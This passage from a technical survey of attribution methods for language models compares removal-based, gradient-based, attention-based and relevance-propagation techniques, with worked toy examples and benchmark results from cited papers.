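| Method | Forward passes for *n* parts | For 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in its tests | 32 to 256 |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 | 101 |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME | about 5*n* to 10*n* | about 500 to 1,000 |
| LIME | thousands by default | thousands |
| ProxySPEX | 2*n* log₂ *n* to 8*n* log₂ *n* in its tests | about 1,300 to 5,300 |
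| SPEX | grows with log *n* | about 20,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ |

MExGen (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) saves passes by scoring sentences first and then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It can use leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP at each level. C-LIME removes at most two or three parts at a time, while L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by combining each part only with its neighbours. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen to explain answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

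To measure accuracy, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens first, up to 20 per cent of the text, and tracked how much the output changed. When Llama-3-8B answered questions about short passages, the three versions of MExGen scored 57.0 with L-SHAP, 56.4 with C-LIME and 54.9 with leave-one-out. PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that scores spans of tokens, scored 38.5 with at least as many passes. MExGen did best in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Leave-one-out was always close to the other two versions, so the extra passes they use to remove several parts of the text together added little accuracy.

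Asking the model which parts of the text mattered takes even less compute, since it requires only one more response. In the same kind of test on news summaries, Granite-3.3-8B's rankings of its own inputs scored 9.5 on one dataset, compared with about 19 for MExGen. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 did better, tying with leave-one-out on one dataset but scoring lower on the other.

Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out itself cheaper for two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Their system, AttriBoT, combines several shortcuts:

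- **Caching.** In a left-to-right model, the keys and values at each position depend only on the text up to that point. When the fifteenth sentence is missing, the model can reuse the stored keys and values for the first fourteen. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made the process 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.
- **Paragraphs before sentences.** With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, scoring the paragraphs and then only the sentences in the best two takes 22 passes instead of 51. Half of those 22 passes run on about a fifth of the text. For the Llama model, paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of their sentence scores.
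- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family can compute how likely the large model's answer is after each removal. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama when the small model had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion. The small model can also select a shortlist for the large model to score. The top ten sentences chosen by the 8-billion-parameter model included 85 per cent of those with unusually high scores in the large one.

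Together, these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. The faster version's scores agreed with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores better than those from earlier methods, including ContextCite. But using leave-one-out as the reference puts ContextCite at a disadvantage, because ContextCite estimates a sentence's effect across many combinations of sentences. In ContextCite's own tests, which deleted several sentences at once, it matched or beat leave-one-out. The two results don't conflict, and neither shows which method is better in general.

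AttriBoT also has the redundancy problem. If two paragraphs repeat a fact, both may score near zero, and the system may discard them before scoring their sentences. When a small model computes the scores, they may not explain an unusual mistake that only the large model makes.

### What replaces the missing part

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that says John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, followed by "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. The deleted sentence's score then reflects both the loss of its own information and the new meaning of the sentence after it. Deleting single words can also leave ungrammatical text that is rare in training data, such as "the capital of the containing Dallas".

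The choice of replacement affects a word's score even when the result is good English. Deleting "never" from the film review gives "Her acting fails to impress", which turns praise into criticism, so "never" gets a high score. Replacing it with "rarely" keeps the sentence positive, so the score would probably be low.

SPEX replaces each removed part with a mask token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried having another language model, BERT, fill the gaps with words that fit the sentence, but found no measurable benefit over simply deleting the parts.

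C-LIME removes only a few parts of the prompt at a time, which keeps the text close to the original but misses a fact that appears in more places than the method removes at once. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences at a time, so it can detect more of this redundancy, but the model then runs on text that is less like the original.

Two methods change the model's internal numbers rather than the text. *AtMan* (2023) suppresses one token at a time inside the attention blocks, so that less of its information reaches other positions. This takes one forward pass per token but no backward pass, which saves memory. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to one token's embedding and increases the noise until the model's prediction changes. If a little noise is enough, the prediction is sensitive to that token. Each noise level tested takes another forward pass, and the altered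 embedding may not correspond to any real word.

### What removal covers

Deleting a word and rerunning the whole network captures the word's effect through every route, because the network recomputes its attention weights, normalization divisors and MLP activations for the new prompt. In the earlier example about the National Digital Analytics Group, leave-one-out would therefore detect any effect "National" has through the attention weights, unless other words provide the same information.

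Removing part of a prompt captures its effects through every route in the model, but it scores only the inputs. It therefore can't find intermediate steps such as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt, or separate a word's direct effect from its effects through other components. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, but they switched off heads rather than removing text, and each combination still needed its own forward pass.

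## Scores from gradients and from attention weights

Leave-one-out needs 1,001 forward passes to score a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A single backward pass gives a gradient for each token, and an ordinary forward pass already computes attention weights linking each token to the ones before it, so turning either into scores takes little computation. However, a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input rather than the removal of a token, and an attention weight describes one step in one head's calculation.

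### Input × Gradient

The simplest gradient method, saliency, uses the absolute size of the gradient as the score. Input × Gradient also takes the size of the input into account. For each number xᵢ in the input, with target y:

score(xᵢ) = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

The product is the fall in y that the gradient predicts if xᵢ drops to zero. In a language model, the inputs are the entries of the token embeddings, so the method takes three steps:

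1. Run a forward pass and compute the target.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient for every entry of every embedding.
3. Multiply each entry by its gradient and add up the products for each token.

In the toy model, y = x1 · x2 + x3, with inputs of 2, 3 and 1. The gradients are 3, 2 and 1, and multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 6, 6 and 1. These match the leave-one-out scores, including the double counting of the product, because y is a straight-line function of each input when the others stay fixed. A language model's output is not a straight-line function of its embeddings, so the two methods usually give different scores.

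Input × Gradient scores differ most from the effect of setting an input to zero when the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example equivalent to y = min(x, 1), which stops rising at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so Input × Gradient gives x a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0.

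Attention heads can saturate too. The gradient of an attention weight *a* with respect to its raw score is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but about 0.001 when it is 0.999. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, almost no gradient flows back through its queries and keys, even though a large change to them could shift the weight to other tokens.

### Integrated Gradients

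Integrated Gradients avoids the flat spot by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IG(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂y/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For y = min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives the correct score of 1.

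In the toy model with a baseline of zero, the inputs at point α on the path are 2α, 3α and α. The gradient for x1 is the current value of x2, 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path, so x1 scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x2 is the current value of x1, 2α, which averages 1, so x2 scores 3 × 1 = 3. The gradient for x3 is always 1, so x3 scores 1. The scores add up to 7, as completeness requires, and match the Shapley values.

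Software replaces the integral with an average over *m* evenly spaced points, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass. With one point, at the real input, the toy scores are the Input × Gradient scores of 6, 6 and 1. With 20 points, the scores add up to 7.3, about 4 per cent too much. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the right answer, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. Adding points doesn't always reduce the error quickly, as the earlier results for a mixture of experts showed.

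If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, 50 points take as much as 100 forward passes. That is about the same as leave-one-out for a prompt of 100 tokens, but about a tenth as much for 1,000 tokens, because the number of points doesn't have to grow with the number of tokens.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend Integrated Gradients mainly with axioms, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from unnatural test inputs. One axiom requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, however they compute it. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom, but layer-wise relevance propagation, covered in the next section, does not. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path, and it is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two inputs that are interchangeable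 in the function and have equal values.

The axioms still leave room for disagreement. Suppose y is the smaller of x1 and x2, where x1 is 1, x2 is 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because y stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

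Another difficulty is that a point halfway between zero and the embedding for "Dallas" does not represent any word. According to Bau Lab's course notes, a 2024 variant called Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients follows a curved path closer to the embeddings of real words and gets better results on sentiment and question-answering tasks. The zero baseline doesn't represent a word either, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of zeros is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

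Despite these limitations, the scores can expose mistakes. In a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, Integrated Gradients linked "how many" to numerical answers, as expected, but it also linked the word "charles" to yes-or-no answers.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradients can also mislead by changing too quickly. The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) stays within 0.1 of the line y = x, but its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(100x), swings between −9 and 11. A gradient taken at a single point could have the wrong sign or be 11 times the line's slope.

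Deep networks are prone to this because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so small local variations can compound. If each of 30 successive slopes is 10 per cent steeper locally than over a wider range, the gradient along that path is about 17 times too steep.

SmoothGrad (2017), which its inventors developed for images, reduces the noise by averaging gradients at *n* slightly altered copies of the input:

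SmoothGrad(xᵢ) = (1/*n*) × Σₖ [∂y/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ]

Each εₖ is a new set of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and each copy takes one forward and one backward pass. In the wavy example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 covers several waves, so the average gradient is close to 1. The same amount of noise barely helps with saturation. For y = min(x, 1) at x = 2, the average gradient is still practically zero. Even with a standard deviation of 1, it is only about 0.16, because few of the altered copies fall below x = 1, where the function slopes.

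A test in *NormXLogit*, by Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), suggests that gradient scores can do badly in larger language models. They ranked the tokens of film reviews by score, removed between 10 and 90 per cent of them in that order, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original classification fell. For BERT, the average fall was 0.245 with random removal, 0.339 with Input × Gradient and 0.367 with Integrated Gradients. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 0.256, 0.236 and 0.220, so both gradient methods did worse than random removal.

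Noise may not be the only reason. To get one score per token, Abbasi and colleagues added up absolute values, which ranks words that oppose the classification alongside words that support it. They also used only 25 points for Integrated Gradients on Llama 2 to save resources. On two other tasks, both gradient methods beat the random order for Llama 2, though by less than 0.03 on one task.

### Attention rollout

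Attention weights are available without a backward pass, but weights from a single layer are hard to interpret. By the upper layers, the vector at each position contains information from many tokens. A high weight on the position of "Dallas" therefore doesn't mean that the head is picking up information from the token "Dallas".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back to the input tokens with a method called attention rollout:

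1. In each layer, average the attention weights over all heads. This gives a matrix W, in which each row lists the weights one position puts on every position.
2. Average W with the identity matrix I, which represents the copy of each vector that the residual stream carries forward: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together. Each row of the product contains one position's scores for the input tokens.

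In an example with two tokens and two layers, the first token attends only to itself in both layers, giving the row (1, 0), and the second divides its attention equally, giving (0.5, 0.5). Averaging this matrix with the identity leaves the first row unchanged and turns the second into (0.25, 0.75). Information from the first token can move to the second position in either layer. Moving in the second layer contributes 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and moving in the first layer and then staying there contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. At the second position, the first token therefore scores 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, and the second token scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

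Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. In the example, it gives 0.5 for the first token and 0.75 for the second. Attention flow is much slower than rollout because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens rather than the square.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, it compared the scores with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement nearly disappeared on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, where the paper compared the scores with gradients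 instead. The correlations there were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order.

In both models, every token could attend to every other. Rollout has another problem in left-to-right models, where more positions can attend to early tokens than to later ones. In the two-token example, the second token's score for itself shrinks by a quarter with every layer. After 32 identical layers, it would be about 0.0001, and the first token would get almost all the credit regardless of its content. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before using either method on such models.

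### Do attention weights explain anything?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter. According to Bau Lab's summary, they found that the weights often had no correlation with gradient-based scores, and that they could often substitute very different weights without changing the model's prediction.

If two tokens supply identical value vectors to an attention head, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so we can't tell from the output which weights the model used.

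Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. In the example, the alternative weights prove only that the head didn't need to take most of its information from the first token. The original weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correctly describe what the head did, but they are misleading about which token the prediction depends on, because either token would have been enough.

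Abnar and Zuidema hold that attention weights can be informative, although it is wrong to equate attention with explanation. This seems right for single heads. A head's weights show exactly which positions it draws on, but you need a removal test to find out whether the prediction depends on those positions.

### Adding gradients to rollout

Rollout omits the value vectors, so it cannot distinguish a head that copies important information from one that copies almost nothing. If the value x2 in the toy model were 0, the head would add nothing to the target, but a method that used only the attention weight x1 would still give a score of 2.

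Rollout also leaves out the MLP layers. Its scores don't depend on the target, so they are the same whether we ask why the model chose "Austin" over "Sacramento" or over "Houston". Because attention weights are never negative, the scores also don't distinguish a token that lowers the target from one that raises it.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, tackled these problems by replacing the raw weights with scores for a chosen target:

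1. Use relevance propagation, which the next section explains, to give every attention weight a share R of the target.
2. Run a backward pass to get the gradient of the target for every attention weight.
3. Multiply the two, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix in each layer, then multiply the layers together as in ordinary rollout.

The gradient restores the score's dependence on the value and the target. In the toy model, the gradient for the attention weight x1 is the value x2, so it would be zero if the value were zero. Relevance also passes down through the MLPs. But setting negative products to zero discards evidence against the target, so the final scores show only support for it.

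In their main test, Chefer and colleagues masked an image classifier's input, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured its average accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the method found the important pixels sooner. Accuracy was 17.0 per cent with their method, 20.1 with ordinary rollout and 24.0 with raw attention weights. Their method gave 18.0 per cent when it used only the attention layer nearest the output, with no multiplication across layers, so most of the improvement came from combining gradients with relevance rather than from rollout. They also tested BERT on film reviews, where their method agreed better than the alternatives with passages that people had marked as reasons for the classification. This doesn't prove that BERT relied on those passages.

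*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) extended the approach to models that combine images with text and to models with separate parts for processing the input and generating the output.

### Two cheap heuristics from 2025

Two later methods skip the backward pass altogether. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, look for prompt tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. Their method, MACS, works as follows for each word the model generates:

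1. Take the attention weights from the current position to every prompt token. Divide any attention to previously generated words equally among the prompt tokens.
2. In each layer, keep only the highest weight that any head gives each token.
3. Multiply that weight by 0.8 and add 0.2, so that one layer with no attention doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.
4. Multiply the results from all the layers, then express each token's score as a number of standard deviations from the average.

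If a token's highest weight is 0.5 in each of two layers, its score before the final scaling is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A token whose highest weights are 0.9 and 0 scores 0.92 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18, although its weights sum to 0.9, close to the first token's 1.0.

Lan and colleagues tested MACS with Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions whose answers appeared word for word in a passage. They measured how highly each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect score. They measured memory and speed separately, while the model summarised 70 news articles:

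| Method | Ranking of answer tokens | Peak memory | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attribution | not applicable | 16.1 GB | 7.5 |
| MACS | 0.60 | 18.0 GB | 5.7 |
| AtMan | 0.32 | 16.3 GB | 1.7 |
| Attention rollout | 0.15 | 42.6 GB | 3.0 |
| Random scores | 0.11 | not reported | not reported |

The memory and speed figures for rollout and AtMan cover only the articles that each method finished processing. Rollout has to handle the full attention matrices and ran out of memory on longer texts. MACS did about as well as AttnLRP, a relevance method, in tests that hid the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens from the model and compared the effects on its answers.

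The ranking test favours MACS in one way, because when a model copies an answer from a passage, some heads are likely to attend directly to the words it copies. The Dallas prompt doesn't contain the answer, so heads cannot attend to it there. The test also used only the generated word at which each method ranked the answer highest, and nobody could identify that word without already knowing the answer. Like rollout, MACS has no target, uses no information about values or MLPs, and cannot identify evidence against the answer. A negative score means only that a token received less consistent attention than the average token.

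NormXLogit, the method that Abbasi and colleagues proposed, doesn't use attention weights. It takes the vector at each token's position after the last layer and applies the model's output layer to it, as if the model were making its prediction from there. It then multiplies the resulting logit for the target by the length of the token's original embedding:

score(i) = ‖embedding of token i‖ × logit of the target at position i

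Embedding length matters because rarer, more informative words tend to have longer embeddings. The method needs only one forward pass and took 0.36 seconds on BERT with 512 tokens, compared with 0.80 for Input × Gradient and 1.79 for Integrated Gradients.

In the film-review test, removing the tokens that NormXLogit ranked highest lowered confidence by 0.341 for Llama 2 and 0.423 for BERT, more than with any of the gradient methods. DecompX, a slower method designed for models like BERT, lowered BERT's confidence by 0.574. NormXLogit was worse at finding words that were enough by themselves to support a prediction. When the researchers kept only its highest-scoring words on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it did worse than random for both Llama 2 and BERT.

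One result casts some doubt on the test, because it suggests that a method can do well just by choosing informative words. Ranking words only by the length of their embeddings lowered Llama 2's confidence by 0.299, which also beat every gradient method. These lengths are fixed before the model processes the review, so they can't reflect how it used the words.

These scores also call for caution in models that process text from left to right, because the vector at each token cannot contain anything about later tokens. In the Dallas prompt, the vector at "capital" contains nothing about "Dallas". The logit for "Austin" at that position shows how well "Austin" would fit after "Fact: the capital", not how much "capital" contributed to the answer at the end of the prompt. Abbasi and colleagues tested Llama 2 only as a classifier and a scorer of sentence similarity, and their language-modelling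 test used RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions.

### What gradients and attention weights cover

The backward pass that scores the input tokens also computes a gradient for every latent. Multiplying each latent by its gradient gives a score for every head output, neuron and residual-stream vector with almost no extra computation. In the toy model, h = 6 has a gradient of 1, so its score is 6. Researchers also apply Integrated Gradients to latents, but this takes more passes.

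A gradient reflects every path through the network, including those through attention weights, normalization and MLPs. In the National Digital Analytics Group example, it would include the influence of "National" on the attention weights, although saturation could make that influence look much smaller than it is.

Attention weights score only links between token positions. For a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 1,024 heads has about 512 million of these weights, but none of them scores an MLP neuron. Rollout and MACS reduce the weights to one score per input token, so neither could identify the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt. A gradient can score those features, although saturation and noise can distort the score, as they can for input tokens.

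## Dividing the output among its causes, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, works backwards through the network, as computing a gradient does, but it passes back shares of the target instead of rates of change. If the logit for "Austin" is 12, LRP starts with 12 units of relevance at the output. It divides them among the activations that produced the logit, then divides each share among the activations one step earlier, and so on until it reaches the input tokens.

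The basic requirement is conservation:

total over the input tokens = total over layer 1 = … = total over the last layer = target

Conservation doesn't settle how to divide each share. That takes a separate rule for every kind of operation in the network, and versions of LRP differ in their rules. In the toy model, y = x1 · x2 + x3 = 7, they differ over the 6 that x1 and x2 produce by multiplication:

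| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP (splits the product equally) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| CP-LRP (holds x1 constant) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Input × Gradient | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats attention weights as constants, so x1 gets nothing. AttnLRP, from Achtibat and colleagues, gives half each to the weight and the value. Both sets of scores add up to 7, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. The equal split matches the Shapley values. Holding x1 constant makes sense if we want to know what information a head moved, given where it attended, but then the scores don't explain why it attended there.

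### The rules of AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules by replacing each operation with a straight-line approximation plus a constant, called a bias term. This term can keep the part of the relevance that no input accounts for.

For a linear layer, where each output zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs, they use the standard ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢwⱼᵢ is what input i added to output j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of that output. Suppose one input adds 6 and another adds −2, for a total of 4, and the output has a relevance of 2. The inputs then get relevances of 3 and −1. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If the layer also adds a learned constant, a share of the relevance stays with that constant.

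An activation function inside an MLP has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the relevance through. This avoids one kind of saturation. In the earlier example, where y = min(x, 1) and x = 2, x gets the full relevance of 1 instead of 0.

Normalization needs more care because doubling every entry of a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged. The gradients of a normalization step, multiplied by its inputs, therefore add up to almost nothing, and nearly all the relevance would go to the bias term. Ali and colleagues had already avoided this by treating the divisor as a constant, so the step scales each entry separately, and AttnLRP does the same. Achtibat and colleagues also prove that treating the divisor this way follows from their general framework if the approximation starts from zero instead of from the observed vector.

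AttnLRP gives each factor in a product of *N* factors 1/*N* of the relevance. An attention head's output is a sum of products, one for each position, so AttnLRP first uses the ε-rule to divide the relevance among the positions. It then splits each position's share equally between the attention weight and the value. A gated MLP multiplies two transformed versions of its input, and each version gets half of the relevance.

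The softmax rule carries relevance from the attention weights back to the raw scores, from which it can reach the queries and keys:

new Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

In this formula, xᵢ is a raw score, sᵢ is the attention weight that the softmax computes from it, and the R values on the right are the relevances of the weights. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 3 and the second has none, the first raw score gets a relevance of 2 × (3 − 0.88 × 3), or about 0.72, and the second gets 0.

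The rule assigns the other 2.28 to a bias term, so it does not satisfy conservation. The justification is that two raw scores of 0 would still produce weights of 0.5 each, so the scores are not responsible for the whole output.

Earlier versions of LRP kept the total constant here, for example by distributing the bias term among the raw scores. In the example, the raw score of 0 would then get some relevance, and the next application of the ε-rule would divide by that 0. Achtibat and colleagues show the result on a question about how high a 1922 expedition climbed on Everest. The relevance values reached about ±10¹⁵, and a plot of them looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct number in the text, while CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the start-of-text marker.

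AttnLRP is still partly affected by saturation. When one attention weight is close to 1, AttnLRP's softmax rule passes almost no relevance to the raw scores, and the gradient there is also close to zero. Inside an attention head, this loses only the half of the relevance assigned to the weights, because the other half passes through the values. A softmax at the end of the model has no second path, so Achtibat and colleagues explain logits rather than probabilities.

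### Every latent from one backward pass

Programming a separate backward rule for every layer is laborious. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that a modified Input × Gradient gives the same scores. The trick is to rewrite a few operations so that their outputs stay the same but their gradients change. Deep-learning software can "detach" a term, which means treating it as a constant during the backward pass. Square brackets mark the detached terms here:

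| Operation | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Product *a* · *b* in AttnLRP | ½*ab* + [½*ab*] |
| Attention weight times value in CP-LRP | [weight] · value |
| Activation function *f*(*x*) | *x* · [*f*(*x*)/*x*] |
| Normalization *x*/*g*(*x*) | *x*/[*g*(*x*)] |

The softmax needs no change, because its rule is already Input × Gradient applied to that one step.

In the toy model, the product becomes ½x1x2 plus a constant 3. The forward pass still gives h = 6. The gradient for x1 is now 1.5, half the value of x2, and multiplying it by x1 = 2 gives a score of 3. The gradient for x2 is 1, and multiplying it by x2 = 3 also gives 3. Detaching x1 instead gives the CP-LRP scores, 0 for x1 and 6 for x2. On the models that Arras and colleagues timed, this version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

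As with ordinary Input × Gradient, the same backward pass also scores internal activations, including MLP neurons, head outputs and, with AttnLRP, queries and keys. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys because they affect the output only through the attention weights.

Achtibat and colleagues used these latent scores to find neurons to edit. One was the cold-weather neuron in Phi-1.5 that stood out for "Arctic". Another was neuron 5687 in layer 18, which raises the scores of words about candy and was the most relevant neuron for "Children love to eat sugar and". They switched off the cold-weather neuron, strongly amplified the candy neuron, and gave the model "Ice bears live in the". It continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness and sand produced "desert" instead.

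These edits show that the scores can help researchers find neurons with recognisable effects, but they are weak evidence that the scores are accurate. Strongly amplifying a neuron that promotes candy words would probably produce candy words regardless of its relevance on the original prompt. A better test would be to switch off neurons in order of relevance and compare the effect with that of switching off randomly chosen neurons.

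### How AttnLRP did in 2024

For input tokens, Achtibat and colleagues ran a larger set of tests. In one, they replaced tokens with a baseline value, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means the method separated important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly. They ran this test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as it classified film reviews and predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. In another, they had the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7b answer questions about passages from the SQuAD v2 dataset and counted how often the top-scoring token belonged to the answer.

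| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia | Answer token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 86% |
| Input × Gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 47% |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |

Gradient-weighted rollout, the 2021 version of Chefer and colleagues' method, multiplies attention weights by their gradients and leaves out relevance. It came fairly close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia, but it does not score neurons.

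AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP varied with the model. On Flan-T5-XL, which lacks Mixtral's expert layers, AttnLRP and gradient-weighted rollout each found the answer token in 94 per cent of cases, and CP-LRP found it in 91 per cent. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to its gated MLPs and to the softmax that chooses the experts.

AtMan beat AttnLRP on Mixtral when the tokens with positive scores were compared with the whole answer, with an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72. The question-answering test also assumes that the model relies only on the answer, although it may well use other words to locate it. KernelSHAP, the sampling method closest to Shapley values, needed too much compute to run on the language models, so its strong results on images could not be checked there. Integrated Gradients was run with only 20 points along its path, the low end of the range reported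 as sufficient in the paper that introduced it.

### Where LRP and leave-one-out disagree

AttnLRP's equal split depends on the order in which a network multiplies. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24:

| Method | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computing (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
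| Equal split, computing 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, in either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two calculations always give the same output, so nothing in the model's behaviour could justify the difference in attributions. The equal split therefore breaks implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. The Shapley values are 8 each in either order.

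To see how much the order matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built a small image classifier with an attention layer that has no softmax, so it can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. With identical weights, AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and both had a correlation close to zero with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for the two orders, as its axioms guarantee, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37.

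In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order, so two people who run AttnLRP on the same model should get the same result. But the proportions are still arbitrary. Values get half of a head's relevance because they enter in the last multiplication, while queries and keys share what the softmax rule passes on from the other half.

The softmax rule itself may be a larger source of error. You and colleagues give the case of raw scores that are large but similar, which produce nearly equal attention weights. Removing one token could change those weights a great deal, but the gradient at the observed scores gives little sign of it. CP-LRP avoids the problem by sending no relevance through the softmax, so they compared the two methods on BERT, using short and long film reviews:

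| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews | Removal test, short reviews | Correlation with leave-one-out, long reviews | Removal test, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The removal test compares removing the highest-scoring tokens first with removing the lowest-scoring tokens first, and larger numbers are better. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did on short reviews, but the two were almost tied on long ones. Switching off the softmax rule one layer at a time improved agreement most in BERT's middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment sometimes helped in the early ones.

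The last row makes it hard to treat leave-one-out as the truth, because both versions of LRP beat it in the removal test, by a factor of two on long reviews. A likely reason is that a long review tends to repeat its verdict. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove that a method is wrong, but it does mean that AttnLRP can't replace leave-one-out as a way to predict, with less compute, what removing a single token would do. These results come from BERT and small test networks, so they may not carry over to large left-to-right models.

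### Relevance that belongs to positions

A transformer also has to represent word order. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding, while Llama and many other recent models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A head can then attend to the previous token because of its position, whatever the word is. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP assign no credit to position.

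When position vectors are added to token embeddings, an ordinary ε-rule fixes the problem. If a position vector contributes 1 to an entry of the combined vector and the token's embedding contributes 3, the position gets a quarter of that entry's relevance. Rotary encodings act in every layer, so their relevance has to be calculated separately in each one. Bakish and colleagues give the rotation half the relevance of each rotated query and key, then add the positive amounts from all the layers to the score of the token at that position.

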